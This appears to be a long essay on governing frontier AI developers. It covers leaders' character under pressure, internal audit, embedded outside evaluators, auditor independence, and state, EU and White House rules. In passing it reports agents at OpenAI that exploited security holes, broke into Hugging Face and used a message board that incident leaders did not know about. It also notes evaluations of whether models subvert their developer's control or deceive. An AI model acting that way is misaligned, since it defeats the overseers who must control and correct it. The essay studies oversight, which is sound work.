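*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes two ways a rule can weaken good motives. People may feel that the rule controls them, and stop regarding the behaviour as their own choice. Or they may feel that whoever made the rule doesn't recognise their good intentions. A rule that people experience as support can instead strengthen their motives, which economists call crowding in. Crowding in is more likely when people have had a say in the decision.

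As evidence, Frey and colleagues compared tax evasion across Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. Where citizens could vote directly on many public decisions, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after adjustments for tax rates, audits and other factors. The chance of an audit and the size of the penalty had no clear effect. The result fits the theory, but cantons with more direct democracy may also have had stronger communities, which could explain both the direct voting and the lower evasion.

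A closer comparison with Haifa is Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell from an average of about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

Parents had helped design the penalty, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. As a last resort, the town could exclude a child, a threat that would have deterred Hume's purely self-interested knaves too. The scheme differed from Haifa's in all these ways, so nobody can tell which mattered.

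Moderate enforcement may be worse than either extreme. In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet and Frey found that people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was moderate. This may be because people who can't rely on enforcement choose their partners carefully, which rewards honesty, while moderate enforcement makes them careless without deterring cheats. If something similar happens in AI, a regulator that seldom acts could make the public and developers' staff less vigilant than they should be.

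A developer's rule is most likely to support well-meaning staff if it helps them in an argument they would otherwise lose. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert does this, because an engineer who pauses a test is following the plan instead of making trouble. Searching employees' phones is much more likely to make them feel distrusted, even when the company has a real leak to investigate.

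Defenders of Hume can accept all this and still want strict rules for the worst risks. If bad behaviour does disproportionate harm, designers should plan for the worst person who might hold an office, not the average one. This reasoning is much stronger for frontier AI than for late pickups, because one reckless decision about AI could do far more damage than a general loss of goodwill. Some defenders also think that competing for power turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that firm limits help them behave better. Crowding out is a good reason to involve staff in writing the rules, but those rules should still include a check on catastrophic decisions.

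### Whether character holds under pressure

People with good motives may not act on them when they are in a hurry. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) tested this on 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building, then walked to another to record it. About half were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious officials have passed him by. The others were to speak on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, some that people were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

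Five of the eight students with time to spare offered some kind of help, as did ten of the 22 in the middle group, but only one of the ten who thought they were late. Questionnaires about the students' type of religious belief did not predict who would help. Students due to speak about the Good Samaritan helped more often than the others, 53 per cent against 29, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

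Some of the hurried students said afterwards that they hadn't seen the scene as calling for a moral decision. Others arrived anxious, apparently torn between helping the man and helping the researcher who was relying on them. Production pressure could have both effects. OpenAI's on-call staff may have seen the alert of 27 June as only a technical question, while a manager who delays a launch knows that the delay will let colleagues down.

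Experiments like this one led philosophers known as situationists to question ordinary ideas about character. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that character traits, as people ordinarily understand them, may not exist. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris more moderately accepted that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in one type of situation, but found little evidence of broad traits that hold across very different situations. He advised people to avoid situations likely to tempt them instead of trusting themselves to resist. A developer following this advice would arrange pay and deadlines so that its leaders face less temptation.

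Personality researchers reply that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of ability. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behaviour on one day poorly predicts their behaviour on another, but that averages over a couple of weeks are quite stable. If any two acts by the same person correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *n* acts correlate at *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Even with *r* as low as 0.2, averages over 20 acts correlate at 0.83. William Fleeson found a similar pattern in 2001, when he asked people to report on their behaviour several times a day.

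This is a good defence of the existence of traits, but safety can depend on one decision instead of an average. A leader's record over many ordinary decisions helps predict the next hundred, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the same person would stop training a model that rivals are about to match. Darley and Batson did suggest that personality has more influence when people have time to think, because among the 16 students who helped, religious outlook was related to how they helped. That is mildly encouraging about launch decisions, which take days or weeks, but not about responses to alerts.

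Neither side's evidence is very solid. The seminary result depends on a handful of people, and Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that the data better supported the parable having an effect than having none. In another experiment situationists often cite, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. A later replication found no such difference. Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most participants obeyed orders to give seemingly dangerous electric shocks, held up better when Jerry Burger partly repeated them in 2009. Epstein's and Fleeson's studies relied largely on self-reports. Pressure clearly changes what decent people do, but none of these experiments can show how large that effect is in a boardroom.

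### Which traits matter in a leader

AI safety writers disagree about what to look for in the leaders of frontier developers. Some give most weight to intentions, which was roughly the bet behind Anthropic's founding, but outsiders can rarely verify intentions. Oliver Habryka, who ran an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, wrote in 2023 that he could only marginally distinguish the moral character of Anthropic's leaders from that of FTX's. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes before a jury convicted him of fraud. Habryka did not accuse Anthropic of anything similar.

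Other writers think a leader's intentions matter much less than their willingness to forgo power. In their view, ultimate goals become decisive only if one company beats all the others. Until then, a leader can nearly always improve the odds of winning by giving up some safety or outside oversight, so these writers care most about how often the leader declines to. Funding safety research proves little by this standard, because leaders can usually do it without giving up power.

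One advocate of this standard trusted Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic, partly because Google already has money, computing power and staff, while Anthropic seemed intent on being first to automate AI research. Anthropic's leaders would answer that a careful company has to stay near the frontier to influence the rest. The comparison also reflects the companies' circumstances more than anyone's character, and Google's Pentagon contract suggests that a rich company can also yield to pressure.

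Others emphasise sound judgement, which a leader needs to forecast well, change course when the evidence changes and notice self-serving reasoning. People who emphasise power accept that judgement matters too, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much weight to give each trait. The traits also overlap, because a leader who wants to win can easily conclude that winning is safest for everybody, and would need good judgement to notice how convenient that conclusion is.

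Willingness to forgo power is the easiest of the three to check, because it leaves a record of delays accepted and control given away. It isn't always a virtue, since a leader could hand the advantage to somebody more reckless. People in this debate also tend to neglect candour, which may matter more than any of the three. OpenAI's directors said Altman lacked it, which he disputes.

### Who gets to lead

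A founder of a frontier developer has to raise billions of dollars, attract scarce researchers and keep investors patient through every delay. The people least willing to yield may have an advantage at each stage, so they may be more likely to become leaders. Ilya Sutskever had a similar concern when he doubted that a saint could end up in charge of AGI.

Even a modest advantage in reaching the top can affect who leads. For example, if one would-be leader in ten never gave up a competitive advantage for the sake of safety, and such people were three times as likely as the others to reach the top, they would make up a quarter of those who got there. A race could raise that share further, because a leader who pauses may fall behind and lose staff or funding to one who doesn't.

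Nobody has measured how strong this effect is among AI companies, and some pressures work against it. Researchers with a choice of employers may prefer a leader they trust. Investors do not always mind caution, as Anthropic's stock market listing showed, though they might have been less keen if its old pledge to pause had still been in force. If selection favours ruthless people, Hume's maxim is closer to being true in fact for the heads of AI companies than for people in general.

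### Twenty decisions

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a check can add to good character. Suppose a leader resists pressure in 95 per cent of difficult decisions. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 20 decisions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

If a board or committee catches half of the lapses, the chance that a lapse gets through falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent per decision, and the chance of 20 decisions without one rises from about 36 per cent to about 60 per cent (0.975²⁰). If it catches nine lapses in ten, the figure is about 90 per cent, the same as for an unchecked leader who resists pressure 99.5 per cent of the time. Improving a committee is probably easier than finding such a leader. A committee that always agrees with the leader catches nothing and leaves the chance at 36 per cent.

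Real decisions are correlated, because the same person makes them under similar pressures. In the extreme case, one leader in 20 gives way every time and the other 19 never do. Each decision still has a 95 per cent chance of going well, but the chance of 20 without a lapse is 95 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if decisions were independent. In a milder case, a company is equally likely to have a leader who resists 99 per cent of the time or one who resists 91 per cent of the time, and the chance of 20 without a lapse is about 48 per cent. The average number of lapses in 20 decisions is one in all these cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer leaders.

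That improves the odds for a company that hasn't yet chosen its leader. But if a company already has the leader who always gives way, a check that catches half of the lapses would almost certainly miss some of the 20. The check would help much more if the first lapse it caught also led to the leader's removal, because on average only about one lapse would get through before then.

A check on the leader helps less when it tends to fail at the same time as the leader. A committee might catch half of the leader's bad decisions in calm conditions but only a tenth of those made when a rival has just released a better model. At the lower rate, the chance of 20 decisions without a lapse would be about 40 per cent, barely better than with no committee. Directors who own the same shares as the leader, and hear only what the leader tells them, are likely to be wrong when the leader is.

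## Auditors, assessors and laws as outside checks

Directors who hear only what the chief executive tells them will tend to be wrong when the chief executive is wrong. A better check needs its own sources of information and interests that differ from the chief executive's. Candidates include internal auditors, outside assessors, independent graders and regulators. How much each adds depends on who appoints it, what it is allowed to see, who receives its findings and whether it can stop anything. A leader who resents the check can try to weaken it in any of these areas.

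### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, or "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Researchers and product managers form the first line, because they create the risks and have to manage them. Specialists in risk, security and compliance form the second, and they advise the researchers and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors form the third. They check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

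Frontier developers already have many people in the first two groups. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that they also need auditors, partly because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone noticing. An internal auditor would ask more routine questions than a model tester, such as who may pause a test at night and how a warning reaches senior managers. At OpenAI in early July 2026, those questions would have revealed that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the agents' message board, which other staff had known about since May.

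Internal auditors usually work through a plan for the whole year, so they might not ask about a problem in time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the frequency of audits as one of the main design choices, along with their scope, the auditors' access to technical information, and whether to use employees or outsiders. Employees make it easier to protect secrets, while outsiders are more independent.

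Internal auditors can only report to the directors, who have the power to stop a launch. Schuett accepts that audits add friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on individuals who can recognise a practice that doesn't work. A reluctant chief executive could underfund the team or keep it occupied with checking expense claims. Companies usually guard against this by letting a committee of the board appoint and dismiss the head of audit. That would help at OpenAI or Anthropic, but much less at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder can replace the directors.

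The model's record in banking is also mixed, since many banks had some version of it before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2015 Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto proposed a fourth line for banks, made up of external auditors and supervisors. AI developers have started to build something similar, but so far they mostly set the terms themselves.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised to match him. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had begun receiving employee-like access by 15 October.

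*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

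A separate review, which METR began before the September pledge, shows what this kind of access can achieve. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was plausibly higher but more likely lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

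Nobody could have found that discrepancy in the public documents. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers still can't check METR's wider conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was two weeks away from selling shares to the public.

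Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR has shown that it will contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it provided little evidence. But METR cannot delay a training run or a release, so it can only publish its views and hope that somebody with more power acts on them.

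### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and most of their work concerns its models, not its decisions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine the company's tests for traits such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work.

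Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Its team gets six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI approves each team member, decides whether to grant requests for further access, and may request redactions. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one OpenAI never meant to release.

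The rules on talking to staff are also tight. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way, though it can say publicly when OpenAI declines. An engineer who was not on the list and had doubts about restarting a test therefore could not discuss them in any depth with Apollo without OpenAI knowing, only weeks after the company dismissed three people who dealt with outside researchers. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise", and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

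Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation and can take disputes there directly. This access is valuable because the committee can halt a release. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### How to audit a culture

None of these pilots is mainly about culture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. It proposes four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the second level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception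 by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

The useful evidence about culture would come from governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues treat culture as slow to change, so auditors would study it in depth periodically and return early after a serious incident.

An auditor investigating OpenAI's alert of 27 June could interview the on-call engineer, the responders and their managers separately and ask each of them who had decided to let the test continue. The auditor could then compare their answers with the messages they sent that night. It would be especially useful to know whether anyone had wanted to stop the test and what they expected to happen if they said so.

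Auditors could also use near-miss records. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff about mistakes that did not end in a crash. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. At an AI company, an auditor could compare the near misses that staff reported with the alerts that monitoring software recorded. If the software logged 50 serious alerts and staff reported three, people were either missing problems or keeping quiet about them. A fall in reports is hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean fewer problems or more fear. The auditor would also need to know what happened to the people who made the reports.

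Safety researchers sometimes grade organisations by level of maturity. The psychologist Patrick Hudson developed a five-level version from the sociologist Ron Westrum's work. At the first level, managers deny problems and blame whoever raises them. At the second, they act after each accident. At the third, the organisation has plenty of procedures and statistics but relies on them too mechanically. At the fourth, staff look for trouble before it happens, and at the fifth, everyone searches for faults and welcomes bad news.

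OpenAI would have been near the bottom of this ladder in early July, when its staff fixed each hole after the agents had used it. Its new rules on alerts belong in the middle. It acted more like a company higher up when it paused its long-task model over failures found in internal use. Teams in one company can be on different rungs, so an auditor should grade them separately. Managers who know the descriptions can also game the ladder easily, which is another reason to rely on records of particular decisions. An assessor would struggle to do any of this under OpenAI's current terms, because none of the four can read the company's internal messages.

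### Auditors who depend on their clients

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that companies might shop around for a lenient auditor. The standard example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company.

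A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and three other economists in 2013, shows how much auditors' dependence on the companies they audit can matter. The law there required many factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors under the usual system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements arranged by the researchers found that 59 per cent did. For a random half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings taken again. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

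Repeat measurements would be difficult in AI because nobody can expect two measurements of a company's culture to match. Random assignment and central payment would still be possible, but they need more qualified auditors than exist today. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want a nonprofit body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the board that Congress created to oversee accountants after Enron.

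Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator shows why rules on assessors' independence matter. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the partnership, but it would still have an obvious reason not to embarrass Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

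Nonprofits can depend on a developer too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions can refuse the next assessment, and METR has admitted that it considered this when wording its report on the Hugging Face incident. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators also need a viable business model (republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund they do not control, would deal with much of the problem.

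### What the AI Safety Index can see

The Future of Life Institute doesn't need anyone's permission to publish its AI Safety Index, and it chooses the reviewers. Those for the July 2026 edition included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Axios reported that seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on published policies, research and news reports, plus the companies' answers to a survey.

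Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Companies tended to be weakest on existential safety, which includes how they would keep control of a much more capable system. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, because customers download and run these models themselves and add their own safeguards. This objection is reasonable for safeguards against everyday misuse but less convincing for extreme risks, since customers can remove safeguards as easily as they add them.

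The index's most reliable finding is probably that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anyone can check this by comparing the old published policies with the new ones, so it depends little on the reviewers' opinions.

The index is a much weaker measure of what a company does when nobody is watching. OpenAI received a C in the same month that its staff restarted the hacking tests, and the reviewers could not have learned about the June alerts from any published document. A company with good writers could also score better than a careful one that publishes little. The survey helps only slightly, because four of the nine companies did not answer it and the rest described themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025), for instance, OpenAI listed METR and several other outside testers of its o3 model. METR had noted at the time that it tested o3 over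 a relatively short period, which a list of testers doesn't show.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says the survey is already influencing discussions inside companies. He may be right, since grades are easy for journalists and job applicants to understand. But a company whose leader doesn't care about a bad grade can ignore it, as xAI appears to have done.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary practices into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's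 failure to follow its own framework.

The last provision makes a previously voluntary promise legally binding. But the company still writes the promise, and can weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the act, and designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". The state may therefore find it harder to use SB 53 to enforce more ambitious promises in OpenAI's other documents.

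The act also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its recent rate of sales. A fine that small could even encourage violations if managers came to regard it as a price, as parents who collected their children late did at Haifa's day-care centres. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is more threatening because it seeks a court order to change the company's practices.

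New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53 but stricter in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, which could gradually build the expertise that most attorneys general lack. SB 53 does not require developers to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois has an audit law. Gujarat's experience suggests that the Illinois law's value will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors and who pays them.

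Federal action could greatly weaken these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His order cannot override a state law, but Congress can. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would override some of the states' rules on audits and incident reports.

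### Powers in Europe and promises in Washington

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any outside body discussed here. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for a company with Anthropic's current sales would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

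Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice, though companies that don't sign the code must still obey the law. Under the code, developers should promote a healthy risk culture, and one listed sign of this is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign.

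These powers cover models that developers put on the European market, so they may not apply to a research model used only inside a laboratory in San Francisco. The Commission also has to be willing to use these powers against companies that the American government may defend.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator and have a board committee oversee the matter, the Associated Press reported. Each company chooses its own auditor and decides what that auditor may see.

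The accord may still have achieved something. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connected its four assessors to the accord, and a public signature makes it more embarrassing for a company to have no auditor. The board committee adds little at OpenAI, which already had one, and at xAI and Meta the founder could replace any committee member who caused trouble. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", so they have little reason to expect him to punish a company that broke its commitments.

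The table compares how well these checks would probably hold up under commercial pressure, after staff changes, and under a leader who wants to avoid scrutiny.

| Check | Commercial pressure | Changes of staff | An unwilling leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit | Can warn the board but cannot delay a launch | Survives if the board protects the post and its budget | Can starve or capture it, unless the board is independent |
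| Embedded assessors | Can publish an unwelcome finding, often with redactions | Depend on short or voluntary agreements that new managers may not renew | Can narrow their access or choose friendlier assessors |
| AI Safety Index | Companies can't delay or redact the grades | Continues whoever runs the companies | Can refuse the survey and ignore the grade |
| California and New York laws | Fines are very small compared with revenue | Duties bind future managers, unless lawmakers repeal or override them | Can write a weak framework and report as little as possible |
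| EU powers | Large fines and withdrawal from the market are serious threats | Duties bind future managers | Can contest decisions, or keep a model inside the laboratory |
| White House accord | No penalty for breaking it | Depends on future executives and presidents honouring it | Can appoint an undemanding auditor and a loyal committee |
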